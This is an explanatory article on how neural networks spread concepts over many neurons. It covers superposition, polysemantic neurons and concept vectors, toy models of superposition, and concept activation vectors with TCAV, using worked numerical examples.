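# How neural networks spread concepts over groups of neurons, and why one vector can carry several meanings

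## What does it mean for a concept to be spread over many neurons?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the network can do its job, such as recognising photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Because nobody designed the network's inner workings, people have to find out after training where it represents a concept such as the colour red.

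In a distributed representation, a concept such as red corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which also plays a part in the patterns for other things. Some neurons seem to stand for one specific thing, but according to *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), many others have no clear match among the concepts that people use.

### Activations as vectors

A layer's activation vector for an input is the list of its neurons' activations on that input. In a toy layer of three neurons, a photograph of a tomato might produce (4, 1, 3). Real networks are much bigger. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied language models with roughly 12,000 to 524,000 neurons across all their layers. It makes sense to look at one layer at a time because, in a network where information only flows forward, a layer's activation vector determines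 everything the later layers compute, including any response to the tomato's redness.

A direction is another list of the same length, with a weight for each neuron. If the direction for red is (2, 1, 2), we can measure how strongly the tomato's vector points that way by taking the dot product. We multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives 4×2 + 1×1 + 3×2 = 15. The dot product grows with the agreement between the two lists, but also with the size of their numbers. A faded photograph of the same tomato that produces (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) therefore gets only 3, even though the pattern is the same.

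Cosine similarity removes the effect of size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The red direction has length 3 (the square root of 4 + 1 + 4) and the tomato's vector has length about 5.1, so their cosine similarity is 15 / (3 × 5.1), or about 0.98. The faded photograph also gets 0.98. A vector of (0, 4, −2), perhaps from a lawn, gets 0 because it is at a right angle to red. The vector (−2, −1, −2) gets −1 because it points in the opposite direction from red.

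None of the three neurons in this example is "the red neuron". The tomato sets the first neuron to 4, but so would an input with the vector (4, −4, −2), which has a dot product of 0 with red. Each neuron also has its own direction, which is (1, 0, 0) for the first. Bau points out that the directions of any two neurons have a dot product of 0, so if every concept had its own neuron, all concepts would lie at right angles. That scheme quickly runs out of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a layer with one neuron for red and one for blue, which can represent purple as (1, 1) but cannot represent any shade of green.

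Experiments can test whether concepts in trained networks behave like directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, had GPT-4 generate pictures of an elephant, a ball, a pink ball and a pink elephant, and fed them to an image network. They then added the vector for the pink ball to the vector for the elephant and subtracted the vector for the plain ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vector for the pink elephant. This alone is weak evidence, since any two elephants presumably have similar vectors. A related test gave stronger evidence. Across ten examples, the sum of the vectors for two separate things (such as a dog and a cat) was significantly more similar to the vector for a picture of both than the two single vectors were to each other. The raw pixels showed no such effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey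 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others, which seems about right.

The idea of distributed representation goes back to the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts a local scheme, which uses one computing element per entity, with a distributed scheme, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. One advantage of distributed patterns is that what a network learns about one entity automatically affects its predictions about similar ones. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the neurons that are active for chimpanzees. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network's prediction about gorillas changes too. The same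 year, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network can acquire such patterns through training.

### Four ways to encode a green square

Neuroscientists have also long argued over local and distributed codes. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew up four small codes for coloured shapes to show the range of possibilities between these extremes. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a different lesson from the same codes in *Distributed Representations* (2023).

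Each neuron in these codes is either on (1) or off (0). Four colours (red, green, blue, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) make sixteen coloured shapes. The table shows how each code represents a green square. In the mixed code, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, as in Olah's retelling. The other patterns were chosen arbitrarily for this example.

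| Code | Neurons | Activations for a green square |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per colour-shape pair | 16 | 0000 0100 0000 0000 |
| One neuron per colour, one per shape | 8 | 0100 0100 |
| Dense code (arbitrary labels) | 4 | 1011 |
| Mixed code (neurons A to F) | 6 | 110 110 |

With one neuron per pair, a green square turns on the sixth neuron and leaves the other fifteen off. The same scheme would need a thousand neurons for ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, but it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion. A neuron in the next layer can also respond to any useful selection of objects, such as green squares and red circles but not green circles or red squares, with only positive weights on the right inputs. Even a classifier for red would work perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red things, although Olah sees no feature for red in the code.

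Using separate neurons for colours and shapes reduces the number needed to eight (and for the larger collection from a thousand to thirty). A green square now switches on two neurons, and whatever the next layer has learned about the green neuron also applies to green stars, even if training never included one. The drawback is that a neuron in the next layer cannot make the odd selection just mentioned. A green square and a red circle together switch on the neurons for green, square, red and circle, and so do a green circle and a red square. Whatever weights the next neuron uses, the two pairs get the same total, so it cannot place both objects it should respond to above a threshold and both of the others below it. Hinton and colleagues had found the same problem with points on a plane, and concluded that an arbitrary association of this kind may need units for specific combinations.

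Whether this code is local or distributed depends on which concepts we consider. Green has its own neuron, so the code is local for colours, but a green square is a pattern over two neurons, so the code is distributed for coloured shapes. Slides from a University of Toronto course define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. They compare the term to saying that an object is "moving", presumably because both descriptions only make sense relative to something else.

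The dense code needs only four neurons because four binary digits have sixteen patterns, exactly one for each coloured shape if "all off" counts as a pattern. The patterns are assigned arbitrarily, like serial numbers. If the green square is 1011, the green circle may be 0100, with no active neuron in common, so there is no reason to expect a direction for green. Suppose the red circle is 0000 and the red star is 1111. The two green patterns add up to 1111, and so do the two red ones. Any weighted sum of the neurons therefore has the same total for the two greens as for the two reds, so no threshold can have both greens above it and both reds below. The code also cannot represent anything in between its items, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners.

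In the mixed code, three neurons, A, B and C, share the four colours. For example, A and B are on for green, A and C for red, B and C for blue, and C alone for yellow. D, E and F encode the shapes in the same way. Neuron A is on for both green and red, so it can't distinguish them by itself. Adding A and B gives a direction that scores 2 for green, 1 for red or blue, and 0 for yellow, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out green. The score of 1 for a red thing is interference, a false signal that the threshold has to exclude. The code becomes ambiguous when two colours are present together, because green and red switch on all three colour neurons, and so do green and blue.

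### Composition and superposition

Olah thinks it is wrong to place the codes on a scale from local to distributed, even though they seem to form one when sorted by number of neurons (sixteen, eight, six, four). Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, a commentary in a debate about the brain, had already found the two words a poor description of how neurons encode things. Olah adds that people use "distributed" for two different strategies.

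Composition breaks a thing down into independent properties and represents it as their sum. Superposition lets a layer represent more items than it has neurons by having the items share neurons. The code with separate neurons for colours and shapes uses only composition, while the dense code uses only superposition. The dense code doesn't separate colour from shape, because its items are whole coloured shapes, as in the code with one neuron per pair.

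The distinction matters because the two strategies compete for the same space. A layer of m binary neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If it has to hold n features that can be on or off in any combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each needs its own pattern to be told apart from the others. The number of features, n, therefore can't exceed the number of neurons, m. If the layer instead has to hold items that only ever occur one at a time, each item needs just one pattern, so there is room for 2^m of them. A layer of twenty neurons can hold at most 20 such features or 1,048,576 such items. However, retrieving the items is harder because it takes a nonlinear step, for the same reason that the search for green failed in the dense code.

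Most of what a network has to represent lies somewhere in between. Properties combine, but usually only a few at a time, and many exclude each other. If at most two of n features can be on together, the number of combinations is 1 + n + n(n−1)/2, and twenty binary neurons have enough patterns for 1,447 features. This upper limit comes from counting alone, and a network whose later layers read features by weighted sums will presumably manage far fewer. Still, the less the features combine, the more of them fit. Olah links this to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. As long as the number of features that are active together stays fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the same regime as one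 with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues found a version of this condition in what they called coarse coding, where each unit responds to a broad range of features and only the overlap of many active units identifies a particular feature. Coarse coding works only when the features are sparse. They assumed on-off units to simplify the analysis, and noted that similar arguments apply to units with more than two levels of activity, as long as the levels have limited precision. Otherwise, a single unit could represent an infinite amount of information. Activations in real networks are graded, so the exact numbers in the counting above apply only to the binary toy model.

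Researchers use the word "superposition" in different senses. In most current work on language models, it means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Klindt and colleagues use it in a sense that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defined in 1990: the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. This is closer to what Olah calls composition.

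### When the axes have merely turned

Olah also mentions a trivial way for a concept to involve many neurons, but sets it aside. For example, the earlier layer of three neurons could represent red with the direction (2, 1, 2), square with (1, 2, −2) and large with (2, −2, −1). Every neuron has a weight in every concept. A small red square produces red plus square, which is (3, 3, 0), so the third neuron's activation is 0 even though both concepts use it. This would confuse anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time. But each pair of directions has a dot product of 0, so the concepts can be recovered without error by taking the dot product of (3, 3, 0) with each direction, which gives 9 for red, 9 for square and 0 for large.

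This layer has as many neurons as concepts, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Rotating the coordinate system back would give each concept its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that rotating the directions away from the neurons is enough to make neurons respond to several unrelated things, even though the directions stay at right angles.

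A rotation is more likely in some parts of the network than in others. Current language models are transformers, whose layers contain neurons in the strict sense, meaning units that each pass their own sum through a nonlinear function. Because that function acts on each neuron separately, the axes affect the computation, and training may favor lining concepts up with them. Layers also read from and add to a running total called the residual stream, where no operation singles out the axes. Barez and colleagues explain that features in the residual stream may lie along any direction, and Gurnee and colleagues do not call its entries neurons.

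### A neuron, a concept, a layer

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three properties of networks that are often confused. A neuron is polysemantic if it seems to represent several unrelated concepts. A concept has a distributed representation if its direction combines several neurons, perhaps two to five of them, perhaps the whole layer. A layer exhibits superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. One can establish polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, and a distributed representation by studying a single concept, but showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons.

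Superposition and distributed representation can each occur without the other. The layer with turned axes has polysemantic neurons and distributed concepts but no superposition. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This model has superposition because it represents 200 features with 100 neurons, but none of the features is distributed because each is represented by just one neuron. (Since a text is rarely both, the model can use context to distinguish the two features.) *Scaling Monosemanticity (2026)* describes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. By Gurnee and colleagues' definitions, that is not strictly true, though they think the two usually occur together.

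Superposition forces neurons to be polysemantic, because when there are more features than neurons, some features have to share a neuron. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from the many polysemantic neurons in real models. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

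Gurnee and colleagues searched a real language model for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases. One was "social security", which the model receives as two separate words although the phrase has its own meaning. In one layer they found three neurons that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. All three also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words that the researchers observed. The sum works because the three neurons respond to different unrelated phrases but overlap on "social security", much as A and B overlap only on green.

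The neurons are polysemantic and the concept is distributed, but this could also happen if each concept had its own direction and those directions didn't line up with single neurons. To check, the researchers compared the best single neurons with the best of a set of random directions in the same layer. The neurons predicted the phrases better, which suggests that the neuron axes are meaningful. Superposition also requires the model to represent more features than it has neurons. The researchers didn't count the features, but argued that there are probably more people whose names GPT-3 can recognise than the model has neurons, which is about five million. This is hard to doubt, although nobody has listed the names.

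## How does a polysemantic vector differ from a polysemantic neuron?

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, studied its neurons by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the image strongly activated one neuron. A single image can hide other things the neuron responds to, so they generated several together and added a term that favoured differences between them. The images for neuron 55 of layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Examples like this suggested to them that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks.

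In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same neuron as polysemantic because it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out the possibility that it detects something cats and cars have in common, because the generated images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape. Such neurons make a network hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.

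In 2020, Olah and colleagues guessed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition. This became the usual explanation, and researchers began to seriously dispute whether it holds for today's models only in 2026.

### Two concepts in one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn superposition in training. They used a tiny network and made up the concepts themselves, so they knew exactly what it had to represent. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. Each number is 0 if the concept is absent and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a smaller number m of hidden values, h, and then tries to restore it:

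h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one concept's direction in the hidden layer. The hidden vector h is therefore the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with rows and columns swapped, gives the dot product of h with each concept's direction. The bias b then adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between the output x′ and the input x, counting errors more heavily for the concepts that the researchers declared important.

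In the smallest interesting case, two concepts, say red and blue, share one hidden neuron, with weights W = (1, −1) and no bias.

| Input (red, blue) | Hidden neuron | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

The network restores each colour perfectly when it occurs alone. If both occur at full strength, they cancel out, and the network outputs neither. If one is stronger, the network outputs only that one, and too weakly.

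Whether this arrangement is better than W = (1, 0), which represents red and drops blue, depends on how often the colours occur together. Suppose the two colours are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. When a colour is present, its strength is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Dropping blue gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4, even if the network always outputs blue's average value. The opposite pair makes errors only when both colours are present, and its average squared error is p²/3. The pair is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller, but if both colours are always present it is four times larger. Elhage and colleagues made this comparison for many combinations of frequency and importance, both mathematically and with trained networks, and found that the best solution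 switches abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

The pair depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network would output −1 for blue whenever red was present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the limits for two concepts that share one dimension: as they become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can account for nearly all of the variation in both, while a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. The hidden neuron in this example is polysemantic, but its sign still distinguishes the colours, because red makes it positive and blue makes it negative. (Part of the 2026 dispute is about reading the two signs separately.)

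### Five concepts in two dimensions

In a network with two hidden neurons, one can draw each concept's direction as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five concepts of varying importance. When the concepts were present nearly all the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, with arrows at right angles. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

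In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.81. Suppose the corners stand for red, striped, blue, square and large, in that order, and the input contains only red at full strength. With arrows of length 1, the dot products are 1 for red, 0.31 for striped and large, and −0.81 for blue and square. The ReLU removes the negative values, but the false signals of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 would remove them too, but it would also lower red to 0.69.

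Longer arrows can make up for that loss. If the arrows have a length of about 1.2 and the bias is about −0.45, red at full strength comes out as 1 again and its neighbours stay at 0. Faint colours still come out too weak. Red at half strength comes out as 0.28, and any colour below 0.31 comes out as 0. The trained networks were similar, with a slightly negative bias and arrows longer than 1.

The filter fails when certain pairs of concepts occur together. With the arrows back at length 1, an input with both red and blue gives only 0.19 for each, because they mostly cancel. Striped lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62. After the bias of −0.31, only striped is left in the output, although it was not in the input. This error is tolerable only because it is rare. If each of the five concepts is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of inputs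 contain more than one.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks, and that the neat geometric shapes might partly be a quirk of the toy model. More recently, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model on a larger scale, where the overlaps are statistical. They trained it on 10,000 equally frequent concepts, about 50 of which were present in an average input. In narrow layers, some concepts had a proper direction and the rest had almost none, although the concepts were interchangeable. Even these layers represented more concepts than they had dimensions. As the researchers widened the layer, it represented more concepts, until all of them had a direction.

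The width at which this happens depends mostly on how many concepts are present at once. If E of n concepts are present, the critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E). For 10,000 concepts, going from 50 present at once to 100 would therefore require a layer about 1.7 times as wide. The individual overlaps are tiny at this scale, but they add up. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions that represents all 10,000 concepts, two directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative. By the approximation that Guo and colleagues use, 50 active concepts would produce interference of about 0.24 on any given direction, around a quarter of the signal from an average active concept.

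### Why moving to directions is not enough

Looking at directions instead of single neurons can separate the concepts that polysemantic neurons mix, but it doesn't always. The sum of three polysemantic neurons picked out "social security" almost perfectly, and the method also works whenever the concepts' directions are at right angles. In the pentagon, however, an input that contains only stripes still scores 0.31 on the direction of red, even though we know that direction exactly.

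No choice of directions can remove all the interference. Suppose we choose five new directions for reading the pentagon and make a table of how strongly each one responds to each concept. Without interference, the table would have 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so its five rows would be linearly independent. But all the responses depend on just two hidden numbers, so at most two rows can be independent. For the same reason, any linear reading of a layer that represents more concepts than it has dimensions will have some interference. Only a nonlinear step such as the ReLU can filter it out.

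Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that when a network has more features than neurons, some feature directions are necessarily polysemantic. To show how a network can cope with this, they describe one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, they can together push a car neuron in a later layer over its threshold, while the neurons for cats, clocks, dogs and dumbbells stay below theirs. The car neuron's clear meaning therefore depends on the threshold as well as the direction.

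Thresholds cause another problem for directions. Doubling an activation vector in a purely linear network would double everything downstream without changing the vector's meaning, but in a real network it can also push additional neurons over their thresholds. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. They proposed describing networks in terms of polytopes, regions of activation space within which the same later neurons are switched on. The network is exactly linear inside each region, so directions there should keep their meaning. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions.

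Interference also affects the connections between layers, where some weights may reflect overlaps between directions rather than anything useful the network has learned. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the whole model.

### When overlap is useful

The concepts in these examples were independent, which is rare in real data. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on concepts that always occurred together and on concepts that never did. With two pairs of co-occurring concepts and two dimensions, the network put the concepts in each pair at right angles. This prevented interference between concepts that were present at the same time, where it would do the most harm. With three pairs there was no room for this, so the concepts in each pair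 ended up side by side.

When the concepts were more frequent, the network merged each pair, representing only the sum of the two concepts and discarding their difference. If red and triangle were such a pair, the hidden layer would record how much "red plus triangle" there was but not how much of each. With three pairs, none merged when the concepts were present less than about 5% of the time, and all three had merged by about 25%.

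Concepts that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, like red and blue in the network with one neuron. This works because the ReLU removes negative interference, and an opposite pair fails only when both concepts are present, which never happens for these concepts.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. The network had to compress each passage's list of words and then restore it, so every word was a concept, and the concepts were correlated as words are in real text. They found that interference often helped. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so "December"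 contributed to the output for "Christmas" when both were present. The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled, so a passage that mentioned every month did not produce a false "Christmas".

"Beatles" is an even clearer case. The network almost completely failed to restore the word when it was the only one in the input. It did much better in real passages, and in 81% of those containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the result. The network evidently uses the overlap between the direction for "Beatles" and the directions for words that tend to accompany it. When those words occur without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

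This seems to conflict with the 2022 result that co-occurring concepts tend to be represented at right angles. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the artificial data, the differences between paired concepts mattered about as much as what they shared, whereas in real text a fairly small number of patterns account for much of the variation. A layer can use those patterns with smaller weights than it would need to give every word its own direction and filter out the interference. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the researchers found more of these useful overlaps when they used it.

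However, even useful overlap disappeared when the layer had enough dimensions. In another experiment, the network was trained on twelve artificial concepts whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the concepts' directions reproduced the circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With twelve, each direction was at right angles to all the others. In this model, correlations determine which concepts overlap, but concepts overlap only because the layer is too small.

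### Several meanings with room to spare

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found concept vectors, which are directions derived from examples of a concept, that had several meanings. In a network they had trained to classify images of coloured shapes, the vector for red meant "red, not green and not blue". They noted two differences from the earlier work of Elhage and colleagues. That work concerned individual neurons, whereas here vectors, and so groups of neurons, had several meanings. The cause also had to be different, because the concepts were not sparse and the network had more neurons than concepts.

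The numbers mostly support them. The simpler version of their images used ten concepts (three colours, four shapes and three textures), and every layer they studied had 64 channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image). The concepts were also common. Each image contained four objects, so if the three colours are equally likely, about 80% of images contain something red. By the toy model's logic, a network gains little from superposition under these conditions.

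A shortage of channels would not explain why the three colours in particular are opposed to one another, since they need only three directions. The 64 channels may be too few if each of the 69 combinations the network had to recognise, such as "striped triangles", counts as a concept that needs its own direction. This would at most explain why some of the combinations overlap.

Nicolson and colleagues instead attribute the extra meanings to associations between concepts, and to training that favours opposed directions for concepts that exclude each other. Their network probably differs from the twelve-concept toy network, which settled on right angles once it had enough room, because the two had different tasks. The toy network has to restore every concept separately, so any needless overlap adds to its error. A classifier only has to get the classes right, and a direction for red that also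 counts against green does no harm if nothing is ever both. The method of finding the vectors may also matter, because a concept vector depends on the examples researchers choose as well as on the network.

I would therefore put less weight on the difference between neurons and vectors than on the difference between causes.

### Three ways to get a vector with several meanings

Interference is the only one of the three causes that requires a shortage of dimensions. When a layer has too few dimensions, a vector for red may respond to stripes only because the two directions ended up close together. If the concepts are unrelated, the pairing is arbitrary, and another network trained on the same data might well pair red with something else. The effect weakens as the layer gets wider. In the model that Guo and colleagues studied, the typical squared overlap between two directions is roughly one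 divided by the number of dimensions.

Contrast between rival concepts produces a contrastive encoding, a direction that is positive for one concept and negative for its alternatives. The extra meanings of a vector for red are then predictable, because they are the colours that red excludes. Co-occurrence produces a combined encoding, which is positive for both concepts. If the only red things in the training data are triangles, the vector for red may respond to triangles of any colour. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and found that it grew as they strengthened the link between red and triangles in the training images.

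| | Polysemantic neuron | Polysemantic vector |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One neuron | A direction over many neurons |
| Example | Neuron 55 in GoogLeNet, for cats and cars | A vector for red that also means "not green" |
| Cause | Superposition, or directions that do not line up with neurons | Interference, contrast between rivals, or co-occurrence |
| Remedy | Read a direction over several neurons | Interference: a threshold or a wider layer. Contrast and co-occurrence: examples that vary the concepts separately |

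The causes can also combine. "December" and "Christmas" overlap because they co-occur, but they would probably overlap less in a layer with more dimensions. It is therefore risky to infer the cause from the overlap alone, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a wider layer would not necessarily stop a classifier from representing red and green as opposites.

Better examples, such as pictures of red squares and blue triangles, can separate the two meanings of a "red triangle" vector only if the layer still records colour and shape separately. In the toy networks that merged co-occurring concepts, the hidden layer no longer contained the difference between those concepts, so no choice of examples could have recovered it from there.

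## How do researchers find the direction that stands for a concept?

Researchers can read each concept's direction off the weights of a toy network, but in a network that recognises photographs or writes text, they have to estimate it from examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular way to do this, the concept activation vector (CAV).

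### Making a concept vector

To make a CAV for red, a researcher first collects a probe set. The positive examples are pictures of red things, and the negative examples are usually random pictures. A few dozen pictures can be enough. For example, Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images from a search engine. The network doesn't need to have "red" among its outputs or to have seen any of these pictures in training.

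The researcher then runs every picture through the network and records the activation vector at one chosen layer. In an image network, a layer usually has several channels at each position of a grid, and Kim and colleagues put all their values into one long list. With text, the researcher must also choose which word's activations to record. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues suggest averaging the activations over the passage, but they note that the average can't distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

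Next, the researcher trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activation vectors apart. The classifier has one weight per neuron, w, and a constant b. Training looks for values that make w·a + b positive when the activation vector a comes from a red picture and negative when it doesn't. The boundary between the two sides, where w·a + b = 0, is a line if there are two neurons, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. The CAV is the normal of this boundary, meaning the direction at right angles to it that points to the red side. No further calculation is necessary, because the normal is just the list of weights w. (For any two points on the boundary, w·a has the same value, so w has a dot product of 0 with the step from one to the other.)

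This procedure always returns a vector, even for a meaningless concept. With 60 pictures and thousands of neurons, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any 30 of the pictures from the other 30. Researchers therefore need to test the classifier on pictures it was not trained on. Nicolson and colleagues report that such classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, and they focused on vectors with at least 90% accuracy.

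Even an accurate classifier can produce a vector that represents more than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes by cosine similarity. The three most similar pictures all showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits. The vector's meaning also depends on the negative examples, because the classifier learns only what distinguishes them from the positive ones.

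### The TCAV score

A layer may contain information about red that the rest of the network ignores. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a test of whether a concept affects the network's output, called testing with CAVs (TCAV). Suppose the class is "fire engine", and h(a) is the network's output for that class, before conversion to a probability, when the chosen layer has the activation vector a. The test nudges a by a tiny amount ε along the concept vector v and measures how fast the output changes:

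S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε

As ε approaches zero, S becomes the directional derivative, which equals the dot product of v with the gradient of h. The researcher calculates S for every picture of a fire engine, and the TCAV score is the share for which S is positive. If moving the activations towards red raises the output for 90 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9.

Kim and colleagues applied the test to two widely used image networks. Some of the results were expected: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

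The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the output very slightly for every picture gets the same score of 1 as one that raises it a lot. The score also becomes uninformative near the end of a network. If no nonlinear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score for a single vector can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left out the last convolutional layer for this reason.

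Random pictures also produce a vector, so researchers need to test a concept's score statistically. Kim and colleagues typically trained about 500 vectors for the same concept, each with a different batch of random negative examples, and used a t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 vectors per concept and compared their scores with those of random vectors, which they made by training classifiers to separate one set of random pictures from another. This comparison is better because random vectors often, but not always, score close to 0.5. Either test can show that a direction has a consistent effect on a class, but not that "red" is the right name for that direction.

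### Why the best readout is not the pattern

A simpler method, which needs no classifier, is to subtract the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This difference of means can point in a very different direction from the CAV, even though both are meant to represent the same concept.

Suppose neuron 1 responds to redness plus brightness, and neuron 2 to brightness alone. For someone looking for red, brightness is noise.

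| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red, bright | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Not red, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not red, bright | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is a poor detector of red, because a bright picture without any red activates it more than a dark red one does. Subtracting neuron 2 removes the brightness and leaves only the redness, so the best readout is (1, −1). A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two sets finds this direction. But redness changes only neuron 1, so the difference between the average of the red pictures, (2.5, 1.5), and the average of the others, (1.5, 1.5), is (1, 0). This vector is 45 degrees from the best readout, with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

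In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used the same kind of example to warn brain researchers against a common mistake. Many researchers trained classifiers on brain recordings and took a large weight as a sign that the corresponding place in the brain was involved in the task, which could lead a surgeon relying on the weights to cut in the wrong place. Someone who made this mistake in the example would conclude that neuron 2 is as important for red as neuron 1, or even that red suppresses neuron 2.

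The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first measurement channel, but the best classifier gives the first channel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92. The second channel gets the larger, positive weight because it helps to cancel noise that the two channels share.

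Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the change that the concept produces a pattern. They also give a formula for getting from one to the other. For a single concept, the pattern is

p = Σw / var(w·a)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together. In the table of four pictures, neuron 1 has a variance of 2.5, neuron 2 has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is also 2.25. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0). The readout itself has a variance of 0.25, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is the difference of means.

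The formula also shows that a filter can stand in for a pattern when the neurons' activations are uncorrelated and vary equally. This suggests first transforming the activations to meet this condition, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines several such transformations for a similar two-input problem. Most of them leave the uninformative input with a nonzero weight, and only partial regression removes its influence. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem extends beyond linear classifiers to common methods for explaining the decisions of neural networks.

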